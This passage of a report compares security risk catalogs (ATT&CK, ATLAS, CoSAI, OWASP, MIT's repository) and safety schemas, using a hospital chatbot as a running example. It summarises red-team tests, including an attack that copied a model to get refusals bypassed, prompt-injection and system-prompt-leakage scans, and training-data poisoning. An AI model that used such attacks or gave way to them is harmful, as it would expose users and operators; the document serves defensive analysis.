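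The most common reason, for 21 techniques, was that the suggested detection methods do not work well. One of these is Execution Guardrails, which ATT&CK's editors also advise against trying to prevent. MITRE suggests watching for programs that gather information about the system, but legitimate programs do this too, so a rule would raise many false alarms. Another 13 techniques target infrastructure other than the endpoints these products monitor, and eight take place on third-party platforms, as when an attacker reads a company's social media. To detect nine others, a vendor would need to know which services each customer uses, and MITRE's advice on another nine was too vague to turn into a rule.

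The remaining reasons each applied to a few techniques, including attacks on hardware and attacks that only a chain of events would reveal. The researchers inferred all the reasons from the catalog. These reasons show why a rule would be hard to write, but the vendors may have had other reasons for not writing one, such as believing that a technique was rare.

It is a coincidence that Rahman and Williams also found 53 techniques without a defense. They counted techniques in version 10 with no SP 800-53 control, while Virkud and colleagues counted techniques in version 11 with no detection rule. Phishing for Information, in which attackers trick people into revealing useful details, has a control but no rule in the three products. The difference is also large for whole tactics:

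| Tactic | Techniques with a control (version 10) | Techniques with a rule in at least one product (version 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 10 of 29 | 24 of 30 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Resource Development | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Command and Control | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Exfiltration | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Discovery is a weak point when coverage is measured by whether a control exists, but most of its techniques have a detection rule. Exfiltration, the theft of data from a network, shows the opposite pattern. The System Monitoring control is linked to all nine Exfiltration techniques, but three products that do such monitoring together have rules for only four. A company might detect the other five with separate tools that watch its network. The control's perfect score for Exfiltration reflects what monitoring could achieve, so a company would have to check its own rules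 to see what its monitoring covers.

### Different labels for the same threat

Coverage also depends on how each vendor tags its rules. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware or criminal groups, that appeared in the rules of at least two of the products. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared any technique tags, and the tags matched perfectly for only one threat.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable because a criminal group can do many different things, and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the products also disagree about the same behavior. Splunk and Elastic have nearly identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup.exe, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic tags this behavior as a technique for communicating with a compromised machine, while Splunk tags it as a technique for stealing data. A company that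 switched from one product to the other could see a gap close under one tactic and another open under a different tactic, while detecting almost the same activity.

Two different technique tags for the same action can both be defensible. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of a single technique as inherently ambiguous when an action is seen in isolation. It gives the example of a command that deletes a folder of logs, which could be routine cleanup or the destruction of evidence. Better editing of the tags would help with careless mistakes, but it would not settle cases in which the attacker's purpose is unclear.

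### Coverage as a guide to priorities

Few of the practitioners who spoke to Virkud and colleagues defended using coverage as a grade. MITRE's guidelines warn users not to treat the catalog as a checklist and shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. One MITRE employee argued that inconsistent tags might be good, since analysts should examine the details of a detection and not rely on the coverage total. A vendor's marketing staff welcomed the results as a counter to product reports that emphasize coverage.

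Practitioners at a company that assesses cyber risk said that customers choose products by their advertised coverage and take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". One employee thought that combining rules with other kinds of detection and confirming that companies had configured their products correctly were more important than addressing every technique.

The better case for measuring coverage is that it helps a team decide what to work on next. Security Boulevard (2026), a trade publication, advises teams to resist the goal of 100% coverage and look at the steps in an attack in sequence, because one may be a better place to stop it than the others. The rankings by Rahman and Williams and by CIS have a similar purpose. For an organization with no controls, a list of 20 is a much more useful starting point than a list of 298.

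A ranking of controls can be right even when the percentages behind it are too high. If every control were half as effective as its links suggest, the order would not change. But the errors are probably uneven, because a very broad requirement like System Monitoring will tend to collect more links than a narrow one that reliably stops a single attack. Somewhat reassuringly, 13 of the 20 controls CIS considered critical overlap with the 20 that Rahman and Williams selected. Both lists depend on expert judgment, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a test would be.

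Using coverage to set priorities can also backfire if a team tries to fill every gap. Virkud and colleagues warn that covering techniques that have only poor detection methods could lower the quality of a product's rules. The coverage percentage would rise, but analysts would have more false alarms to deal with.

### Measuring the depth of detection

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense tries to measure how much detection a technique tag represents in its Summiting the Pyramid project. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) presents the project's newest version, which breaks each technique into implementations, the distinct ways of carrying it out. For instance, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows by using PowerShell, editing the Registry (the system's settings database), or running schtasks.exe. If a team's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, the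 team's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8, whereas an ordinary coverage map would mark the technique as covered.

The project also scores detection quality in two ways. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal a rule matches, and precision is how well that signal separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that matches one malicious file's name may be precise, but it is not robust because the attacker can rename the file. A signal that attackers cannot avoid is robust, but it may be imprecise because it also appears constantly in legitimate work. The ipconfig.exe rule that Strom and colleagues describe would presumably score badly on both, partly because administrators also run that program for ordinary reasons.

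The Detection Coverage Calculator automates the scoring. It reads rules in Sigma format and compares them with a catalog of implementations. The team used a language model to help build this catalog from ATT&CK's examples and a public library of attack tests. A separate dictionary supplies the scores for robustness and precision, so an analyst does not have to assess each signal by hand.

This is clearly better than counting tags, but it has the same recall problem at a more detailed level, because the eight implementations are only the ones somebody has identified. If attackers know a ninth, 2/8 overstates coverage. The calculator also works from the text of the rules, so a team still has to confirm that the rules are switched on and receive the right data.

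A simpler way to look for thin coverage is to count the kinds of data that could reveal a technique. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) did this for 333 techniques and sub-techniques that 44 groups, malware families and campaigns had used against healthcare organizations. They used version 15.1 of ATT&CK, which had detection guidance for 294 of the 333 (88%). They defined thin coverage as two or fewer data sources for a technique. Reconnaissance techniques had an average of 0.67 data sources, and Exfiltration techniques had an average of 5.0.

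The researchers conclude that detection guidance is weakest where attackers concentrate their effort, but their figures support this only in part. Defense Evasion, the most common tactic, averages 3.69 data sources, which they rate as adequate. Reconnaissance has the fewest data sources, but none of its techniques reached either of their top two priority levels. They explain that early preparation leaves few traces and so appears in few public reports. The data therefore cannot show how much effort attackers put into preparation. The number of data sources is also an imperfect measure of depth, because one good source may detect a technique that five poor ones miss.

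Rahi and colleagues identify 42 techniques as immediate priorities and report that only 12 of them have a Sigma rule. This is surprising because Virkud and colleagues found Sigma rules for 79% of all techniques in 2022, and one would expect the techniques attackers use most to have more rules than average. The two studies used different versions of ATT&CK, and Rahi and colleagues included sub-techniques, which may account for some of the difference. Rahi and colleagues also do not explain how they matched rules to techniques, so their search may have missed rules for some of the 30 techniques that appear to have none. A hospital should do its own search of the Sigma collection before paying anyone to write new rules.

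## Failures that have no attacker

If a nurse emails a patient's records to the wrong address, the records leak even though nobody attacked the hospital. ATT&CK has no entry for this mistake, so none of the coverage figures above reflect it. Security teams do log such events, and their logs give a rough idea of how much a schema built around attacks leaves out.

### Seven kinds of action

Many of these records use VERIS, the vocabulary behind Verizon's annual reports on data breaches. Analysts describe each incident by who caused it, what they did, which assets it affected and how. The actions in an incident fall into one or more of seven categories. When analysts at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapped VERIS to ATT&CK, they left out three of these categories.

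| Action | What it includes | Mapped to ATT&CK? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Malicious software that runs on a device | Yes |
| Hacking | Getting around security mechanisms to reach or harm data | Yes |
| Social | Deceiving or pressuring people | Yes |
| Misuse | Using legitimate access for an unapproved purpose | Yes |
| Physical | Deliberate acts that involve proximity, possession or force | No: ATT&CK does not cover physical attacks |
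| Error | Anything done, or left undone, incorrectly or by accident | No: not intentionally malicious |
| Environmental | Floods, earthquakes and hazards in the immediate surroundings | No: accidents, with no malicious intent |

Physical attacks do have an attacker, so only Error and Environmental are missing for want of an adversary.

Misuse is hard to classify because an insider can knowingly break a rule without intending harm. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* counts 766 breaches in which insiders misused their access, and convenience was the motive in 60% of those with a known motive. A typical example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. An analyst could record this in ATT&CK as data theft, but only by treating the employee as an adversary.

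### Errors as a share of breaches

Verizon sorts breaches into patterns, one of which, Miscellaneous Errors, covers mistakes by an organization's own people. The most common mistakes in the 2026 report are sending data to the wrong recipient, putting a database on the internet without proper access controls, and losing things. Verizon calls an incident a breach only when data definitely reached someone unauthorized.

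The pattern's share of breaches fell from 25% in the 2024 report to 12% in Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) and 8% in 2026. The counts behind those percentages lead to a different conclusion. For 2024, Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* gives the number of error breaches, and SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the total number of breaches. The 2025 total comes from a press release, Verizon (2025), and the error count for that year is 12% of that total.

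| Report | All breaches | Error breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 2,671 | 25% |
| 2025 | 12,195 | About 1,460 | 12% |
| 2026 | 22,624 | 1,750 | 8% |

Between the last two reports, the number of breaches caused by errors rose by about a fifth, while the total nearly doubled. About 70% of the additional breaches belong to the System Intrusion pattern, which contains most ransomware attacks. Verizon added contributors for 2026 and expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware groups and on extortion and espionage campaigns, and it warns that ransomware may be overrepresented. These changes in data collection probably explain most of the latest fall in errors' share of breaches. If the total had stayed at the previous report's 12,195, the same 1,750 errors would have made up 14% of breaches.

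The earlier fall is harder to explain because the count dropped too. Verizon had suggested that the high figure in 2024 might reflect more carelessness, or new contributors whose data made more errors visible. Since contributors change, some of the later drop may also come from a change in who sent data. End users made 87% of the errors in the 2024 report, but by the 2026 report developers and system administrators were also near the top of the list.

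The share also varies by region and industry within a single year. In the 2026 data, it was 14% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Computer Weekly. Errors have been among the three most common patterns in healthcare for as long as Verizon has tracked them, but they are not in the top three for manufacturing. A hospital should therefore not plan around the overall 8%.

All these figures leave out mistakes that nobody noticed and most process failures unrelated to data security. For example, a test that overstates a chatbot's accuracy exposes no records, so Verizon's count of breaches would not include it.

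### Controls with no linked technique

A similar gap appears among the defenses. Rahman and Williams found no linked technique for 197 of the 298 controls in SP 800-53, which might suggest that two-thirds of the standard does nothing against attackers. But in many cases the Center's analysts had decided in advance not to look for a link. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* excludes nine of the standard's 20 families of controls, for three kinds of reason:

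- Awareness and Training, Planning, Program Management, Personnel Security, Maintenance, and the family on handling personal information are general or procedural, and do not address specific threats.
- Audit and Accountability and Incident Response detect attacks but do not mitigate them.
- Physical and Environmental Protection deals with buildings and other physical space.

These nine families contain 115 of the 298 controls, and only two of the 115 have a link. The scope decision therefore accounts for 113 of the 197 blanks, or 57%. The other 84 are in families that the analysts did consider, including all 12 controls for supply chain risk.

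The analysts applied their rules inconsistently. They give Incident Monitoring as an example of a control to leave out, but it is one of the two with a link. They also exclude controls that only monitor an attacker, yet System Monitoring has more linked techniques than any other control.

Some of the excluded controls help against errors. For Miscellaneous Errors, Verizon recommends training employees to handle data properly and teaching them how people expose it by accident. Excluding the training family is reasonable in a mapping of attacks, but a company that ranked its controls by the number of linked techniques would put this training at the bottom.

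In Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, CIS says that some of its basic Safeguards, such as keeping track of an organization's computers and software, may not count as defenses in ATT&CK. CIS still considers them necessary because other Safeguards, such as updating servers, depend on knowing what the organization owns.

Whether such a measure gets credit depends partly on who makes the links. The SP 800-53 control for an inventory of system components is linked to 42 techniques, and Rahman and Williams include it among their 20 critical controls. The Center's analysts evidently thought that knowing what you own helps against attacks, even if indirectly.

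### One mistake to record

Safety engineers have schemas that do not require an attacker. To compare three of them, suppose the hospital keeps its chatbot's conversations with patients in an online database. An engineer turns off the login requirement to test a connection and forgets to turn it back on. For three weeks, anyone who finds the address can read the conversations. Then a security researcher finds the database and alerts the hospital, which is how most misconfigurations in Verizon's data are discovered.

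If a criminal had found the database first and taken the data, ATT&CK would have covered the theft. It lists taking data from cloud storage as a technique, and Rahman and Williams count 33 controls for it, the second-highest number for any technique. But ATT&CK has no entry for the engineer's mistake, which would have been the same whether or not a criminal found the database first.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

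Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts with the parts of a system or the steps in a process. For each one, a team asks how it could fail, why, and with what result. The US military issued a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and engineers in many industries still use versions of it. The entries in BenchRisk, a catalog of problems with AI benchmarks, are also failure modes.

The hospital's entry might look like this:

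| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Process step | Restore normal settings after a connection test |
| Failure mode | Login requirement stays off |
| Cause | Engineer forgets, and there is no checklist |
| Effect | Strangers can read patients' conversations |
| Existing mitigation | Monthly scan for databases open to the internet |

Nothing in the entry requires anyone to have bad intentions. Teams traditionally rate each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings:

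risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection rating means that the failure is hard to catch. If the team chose 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection, the product would be 252. A daily scan would catch the mistake sooner, so the team might lower the detection rating to 3, which would reduce the product to 108.

The number helps a team decide what to discuss first, but the ratings are judgments, and multiplying them can hide important differences. A catastrophic failure that rarely happens (10 × 2 × 2) gets the same score as a trivial one that happens constantly (2 × 10 × 2). Teams using FMEA also tend to consider one failure at a time, so they can miss accidents in which every part works as intended.

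### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to find accidents of that kind. It treats safety as a control problem. People and machines give instructions and receive feedback, and a wrong instruction can cause harm even if nothing has broken.

An analysis has four steps:

1. The team decides which losses it wants to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Here, one hazard is that strangers can read the conversations, and another is that doctors cannot.
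2. The team draws the control structure. The hospital's security staff set rules for the engineer, the engineer changes settings on the cloud platform, and the platform's dashboard shows the engineer the result.
3. The team looks for unsafe control actions, which are instructions that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
4. The team works out why somebody might give, or fail to give, each of those instructions.

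In the third step, STPA prompts the team to check four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the action "require a login", they could be:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The engineer leaves the login requirement off after the test |
| Taken when it creates a hazard | The engineer requires a login that doctors on duty do not have |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer requires a login only after loading the conversations |
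| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The engineer drops the requirement when a project ends, before anyone deletes the conversations |

The first row is the hospital's actual mistake, and the fourth step of the analysis is to work out how it could have happened. The engineer may have forgotten to restore the login. Or the dashboard may label the database "test", so the engineer sees no urgency in restoring the login, unaware that a colleague has loaded real conversations without changing the label. In that case, the dashboard works correctly and the engineer's decision is sensible given what it shows, so a reminder to be careful would do little good. It would be better if the platform required a login for any database with patient data, whatever its label.

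STPA takes more work than listing failure modes because the team has to model who controls what. It is most useful when several people or systems share responsibility, as they often do in a hospital.

### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, usually the point at which people lose control of something dangerous. Its possible causes spread out to the left and its consequences to the right, which gives the diagram its shape. Users of the method call the causes "threats" even when nobody means any harm, and they call mitigations "barriers". One path through the hospital's diagram would be:

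engineer leaves login off → [colleague reviews settings] → database open to the internet → [daily scan] → strangers copy conversations

The brackets mark the barriers. The review could stop the database from being open at all, while the scan could limit the damage by finding the open database quickly. An ordinary risk-to-mitigation graph would just link both to the same risk.

A bow-tie diagram can also record how a barrier degrades. Suppose the daily scan checks only the servers on the hospital's list, and nobody has added the server with the open database. The scan runs every morning but misses the database. The out-of-date list is an escalation factor, a condition that weakens a barrier. The team can add another safeguard against it, such as software that automatically adds each new server to the list.

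This gives the inventory that CIS considers necessary a clear place in the schema. The scan depends on the inventory, even though the inventory doesn't directly stop anyone from reading the conversations. The escalation factor also shows why the scan covers this risk only nominally. Somebody still has to notice that the list is out of date, and a diagram with no escalation factors may only mean that nobody looked for any.

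The hospital can add an attacker to the same diagram as another cause on the left, such as a criminal who steals an administrator's password and turns off the login requirement. The colleague's review would probably not help, because the criminal would not ask for one, but a working scan would still find the open database. The team can then see which barriers help against both mistakes and attacks.

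All three schemas can miss failures too, because a team can record only those it thinks of. Their results are also harder to compare between organizations. Two hospitals can compare how many of ATT&CK's techniques they cover because they share the same list, but each would draw its own bow-tie diagram.

### ATT&CK's scope

Errors fall outside ATT&CK's scope, so their absence is not a flaw. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base of how external adversaries break into and operate within computer networks, and the Center's VERIS mapping gives a reason for each category it excludes. The narrow scope also lets MITRE organize entries by the attacker's goal and document them with reports of real attacks. An entry for an engineer who forgets to restore the login requirement would have no attacker's goal and no criminal group to list.

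VERIS covers both attacks and errors in one vocabulary, though it describes attacks in less detail than ATT&CK. Keeping separate catalogs for attacks and errors is also reasonable, as long as people remember to use both. Some buyers of security products mistake coverage of ATT&CK for coverage of risk in general.

Someone who copies ATT&CK's schema for a new catalog also copies its decision to cover only attackers' behavior, perhaps without noticing. That decision may suit a catalog of network intrusions but be wrong for a field in which mistakes do much of the harm. Even in network security, a company that defends against 86% of ATT&CK's techniques faces risks beyond the remaining 14%, because ATT&CK doesn't include the mistakes behind the 1,750 error breaches Verizon reported.

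## Attack catalogs for AI systems

MITRE has applied ATT&CK's schema to AI. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, MITRE started a catalog of attacks on machine-learning systems with Microsoft and other contributors in 2020, and relaunched it in 2021 as ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Two other lists that AI security teams use, the OWASP Top 10 for language models and the Coalition for Secure AI's risk map, list risks, whereas ATLAS lists attack techniques, so they have slightly more room for failures that involve no attacker.

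### What ATLAS takes from ATT&CK

Like ATT&CK, ATLAS has tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and mitigations, along with case studies of attacks. The first release had 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE (2021) imported from ATT&CK. The May 2026 release also has 16, and 14 of them still correspond to ATT&CK tactics. The other two are AI Model Access, in which an attacker gains a way to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker prepares an attack for that particular model.

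CyberDefenders describes a 2020 exercise that shows why MITRE needed the extra tactics. Microsoft's testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources automatically. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, used the copy to find inputs the model handled badly, and then got the real model to approve requests it should have refused. They never touched the code, so a catalog of attacks on computers and networks would not have covered most of what they did.

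The overlap is smaller among techniques. MITRE publishes explicit ATLAS cross-references for only 33 of the 333 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques that Rahi and colleagues studied in attacks on healthcare.

ATLAS kept ATT&CK's focus on attackers. In the data file for its November 2025 release, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, every tactic's definition begins with "The adversary is", including for the two tactics that MITRE wrote specifically for AI.

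### A catalog that changes every month

The September 2025 release of ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations, according to MITRE. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 techniques and 32 mitigations by November. CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques in the release of May 27, 2026, or about 170 with sub-techniques. The number of techniques grew by about half in eight months.

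Much of the growth in MITRE ATLAS concerns AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email or running code. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) also announced that MITRE had moved to monthly releases. This gets new attacks into the catalog sooner, but mappings to ATLAS will probably go out of date even faster than mappings to ATT&CK.

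MITRE publishes ATLAS as a single data file, so a team can list the techniques with no linked mitigation in the release it uses. The AI Attack Staging tactic is a good place to look for hard cases because attackers can carry out some of its techniques offline, for instance by training a copy of a model on their own machines. MITRE describes these techniques as difficult to mitigate. Defenders have the same trouble with ATT&CK's Resource Development tactic.

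Whether a technique appears to have no mitigations can also depend on which of MITRE's catalogs the team checks. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists six mitigations for Poison Training Data, in which attackers tamper with the data a model learns from. D3FEND's page for the same technique, MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, lists no defenses because nobody has yet recorded which digital artifacts the attack involves.

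### Evidence for the attack

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each ATLAS technique by the evidence behind its use:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: testers have shown that it works on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The first grade lets MITRE list attacks that no one has yet suffered, and users can filter these out on the website. The grades don't measure how easy a technique is. MITRE rates using journal and conference papers to plan an attack as feasible, but rates using preprints, which haven't been peer reviewed, as demonstrated. Reading a preprint is no harder than reading a published paper, so the difference presumably reflects the examples MITRE has collected.

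Poison Training Data is graded "realized", the top grade, which means that attackers have poisoned training data in practice. The grade is not evidence that any of the six mitigations would stop them.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) adds the strength of a project's controls to the links between techniques and mitigations, so a weak control no longer counts as much as a strong one. An assessor inspects the project's files, such as build logs and security scans, and scores each control from 0 to 3. Software combines these scores into a strength for each ATLAS mitigation, then rates how feasible each technique remains, also from 0 to 3.

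They tested this on five open-source AI projects. For KServe, which runs models for other applications, they hypothetically raised the scores of selected controls to the maximum. The number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from 2 to 9, but the worst rating stayed the same because other controls were still missing. They also proved that strengthening a control can never raise a technique's feasibility rating in their system. The proof covers only the scoring rules, so someone would still have to attack KServe to learn whether the ratings are right.

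### The CoSAI risk map

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, maintains a map that links risks to controls and to the components of an AI system. In November 2025, its working group compared 15 of the risks and 8 of the controls with ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 and other frameworks. The notes by CoSAI (2025) name four risks with no direct ATLAS technique:

- Unauthorized training data, such as data a developer has no permission to use.
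- Excessive data handling, such as keeping more of users' data than necessary.
- Inferred sensitive data, such as a model's guess about somebody's health.
- Insecure model output, such as harmful code that an application runs without checking it.

CoSAI's explanation is that these risks are about policy and compliance, while ATLAS is about attacks. This fits the first two risks better than insecure output, since an attacker could well be the reason a model produces harmful code.

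All four risks have a counterpart in the OWASP list, but some of the matches are loose. For example, CoSAI pairs unauthorized training data with OWASP's Data and Model Poisoning, but a developer who trains on accurate hospital records without permission has not poisoned anything. Someone counting links would still find this risk in OWASP's list and not in ATLAS. CoSAI warns that some of its mappings are approximate, and that an empty field can mean either that no clear match exists or that the working group was unsure.

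Some of the map's fields also assume an attacker. For each risk, CoSAI records the minimum access an attacker would need. For unauthorized training data, this is a position in the supply chain or at a service provider. But the developer who uses the hospital's records without permission may already have access to them.

CoSAI includes evaluation among the eight stages of an AI system's life. It assigns that stage to risks that developers should test for before release, such as prompt injection. Its list of 15 risks does not include the risk that a test gives a misleading result.

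### Which defense closes which OWASP category?

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of common security flaws in websites, publishes a Top 10 for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition lists prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain vulnerabilities, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses, misinformation, and unbounded consumption. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, because a model can give a wrong answer to an honest question. OWASP also has a Top 10 for AI agents, according to the review of threat catalogs in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

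With only ten categories, it is easy for a vendor to advertise complete coverage. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested what such coverage depends on by switching defenses on and off. The targets were four small simulated chatbots:

1. One had no defenses.
2. One had a filter that refused requests containing suspicious phrases.
3. One had budget controls, which limited the length of answers, the choice of model and the number of requests per second.
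4. One had both, plus a login for the chatbot's list of tools and software that removed passwords and personal data from messages.

An automated scanner sent 17 probes, or test attacks, covering five of the ten categories. One probe could produce several findings because the scanner tried it in more than one place. Maiorano ran the scan ten times on each chatbot and got the same counts every time.

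| Category | No defenses | Filter only | Budget controls only | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total findings | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The filter removed the findings in the two categories it was meant for. The budget controls appear to do even better, mostly as a side effect of their limit of five requests per second. They rejected every request over that limit, whatever it contained, so many of the scanner's rapid probes never got through. Maiorano points out that a company might later relax the limit for its heaviest users and bring back an information leak it did not know it had.

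A second experiment used 60 attack templates and five rewordings of each, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time Maiorano sent the requests slowly enough to stay under the limit, and the budget controls blocked none of them. The filter blocked 4 of the 20 original prompt injections (20%) and 5 of the 100 reworded ones (5%). For system prompt leakage, in which a chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, it blocked 2 of the 8 originals (25%) and none of the 40 rewordings.

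The filter eliminated every prompt injection finding in the first experiment, but in the second it let through 80% of the original prompt injections, before Gemini reworded them. The rewording made the filter less effective still, but by less than the drop between the two experiments. A company that relied on the first experiment would have recorded prompt injection as closed.

Maiorano concludes that budget controls resist rewording. This is plausible, since a limit on requests doesn't depend on what they say, but the block rate was already zero, so rewording could not have lowered it. The simulated chatbots are also much simpler than real ones. Maiorano also tested the full set of defenses in front of a real model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got the same block rates as with the filter alone. But the test detected refusals only by a standard phrase or an error code, so it may have missed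 refusals that the model worded differently.

Maiorano left five categories untested, including poisoning and misinformation, because they arise in parts of an AI system that the simulated chatbots lack, such as the training data. These categories are also the most similar to a faulty evaluation.

### One event in three versions

Suppose the hospital chooses its symptom-checking chatbot by its score on a test of medical questions, but the developer trained the model on data that included the answers. This is known as contamination. The score is too high, so the chatbot gives worse advice than the hospital expects. Whether anyone can record this in ATLAS depends on how the answers got into the training data.

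In the first version, an outsider plants the answers. A company that sells training data hides them in a free sample that the developer downloads, so that models trained on its data will score well. ATLAS has several entries for this. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers the release of the sample, and *Data*, a kind of supply chain compromise, covers its route to the developer. *Poison Training Data* covers the tampering.

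MITRE's definitions fit the outsider's actions well but the purpose less well. MITRE describes poisoning as a way to embed a vulnerability that the attacker can activate later, which doesn't happen here. *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers making a dataset less useful or less trusted, which is roughly the opposite of what the seller wants. An analyst could still record the event without stretching any definition very far.

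In the second version, the developer collects millions of web pages and doesn't notice that one of them contains the test. The training data, the model and the inflated score could all be the same as before. But all four entries describe what an adversary does, and this version has no adversary, so the catalog has no entry for it.

ATLAS contains a mitigation that could help with accidental contamination but has no entry for that risk to link it to. According to PromptRiskDB's *Sanitize Training Data*, MITRE recommends filtering data before training and links this measure to four techniques. A filter could remove test questions whether a criminal or a careless engineer had let them in. It would need a copy of the questions to compare against, because a correct answer to a medical question doesn't look malicious.

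The third version, in which the developer knowingly adds the answers, depends on who is deceiving whom. An engineer who does it secretly to earn a bonus is an insider acting against their employer. Huang and colleagues include this case when they apply ATLAS, since one of their three classes of attacker is an insider with authorized access who can manipulate training data. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) also has a separate knowledge base of techniques insiders use.

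If the company's managers approve the plan, the event fits ATLAS badly. MITRE wrote ATLAS for organizations that defend their own systems, and its tactics refer to "your AI environment" and "your AI systems and data". Here the system's owner is cheating the hospital. An analyst could enter the event under Poison Training Data, but then the people who contaminated the data would be responsible for sanitizing it, and the hospital controls neither the data nor the filter.

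An outside observer may also be unable to tell the accidental version from the deliberate one. The Center plans to study a similar problem in its insider data, where harmless actions such as compressing files can be part of a theft. If an old email showed that the engineer had known about the test answers all along, an event with no entry in ATLAS would then have one, even though the chatbot had not changed.

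*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a newer draft taxonomy from NIST, has the same focus and organizes attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until December 18 (NIST, 2026).

### The case for staying narrow

This doesn't mean MITRE should add accidents to ATLAS, since a catalog limited to attacks can be detailed. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates ATLAS the most comprehensive of the catalogs it reviewed for attacks on models and their supply chains. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the catalog for planning defenses, partly because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality.

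Attack techniques are also easy to test. MITRE reports that in 2023 the ATLAS team added working versions of some techniques to Caldera, MITRE's tool for simulating attacks. Cunningham and Dotter report newer scenarios for prompt injection against company chatbots. A team can run one of these against its own chatbot to see whether the defense holds, and this kind of test is the best remedy for nominal coverage. A risk such as managers approving a misleading test is much harder to run as an exercise.

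Another reason is that Huang and colleagues treat security (deliberate attacks) and safety (unintended failures) as separate domains that need different assessment methods. Their feasibility score assumes that an attacker with the necessary access can keep trying, so what matters is whether the attack is possible at all. For an accident, the hospital would also want to know how often it happens.

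These are good reasons to organize ATLAS around attackers, but accidents can be observed and tested too. For example, a developer can search its training data for the questions on a test, and plant a few harmless ones there to check that the search works. A separate catalog of accidents could therefore have evidence standards as strict as ATLAS's. It could also reuse some ATLAS mitigations, starting with Sanitize Training Data.

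## General catalogs of AI risks and mitigations

General catalogs of AI risk describe what goes wrong, whatever the cause, so they can include accidents such as a developer unintentionally training a model on the answers to a test, which ATLAS has no entry for. MIT, IBM and the company Credo AI maintain three of the best-known catalogs. MIT's is by far the largest, but only the other two link risks to mitigations.

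### The AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative compiled its repository from existing lists of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The first version, released in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 documents. The often-quoted figure of over 1,600 risks from 65 documents predates the fourth version, which added nine documents (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

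The repository probably contains far fewer than 1,725 different risks. Each entry is a category or subcategory from one of the documents, so a broad heading such as "privacy risks" and a narrower risk under it, such as the leak of sensitive information, can be separate entries. If ten documents cover privacy, the repository has at least ten entries on it.

MIT sorts the entries in two ways. Its causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

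| Question | Answers, as shares of the classified risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | An AI system 42%, people 38%, other 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" mostly means that the source document was unclear, or that the risk arises from people and AI systems together.

This schema can record all three versions of the contaminated medical test. The developer who missed a page of test questions caused a human, unintentional, pre-deployment risk. The outsider who planted the answers and the managers who approved cheating each caused a human, intentional, pre-deployment risk. The taxonomy doesn't separate the outsider from the managers, a distinction that matters to a hospital deciding whom to trust.

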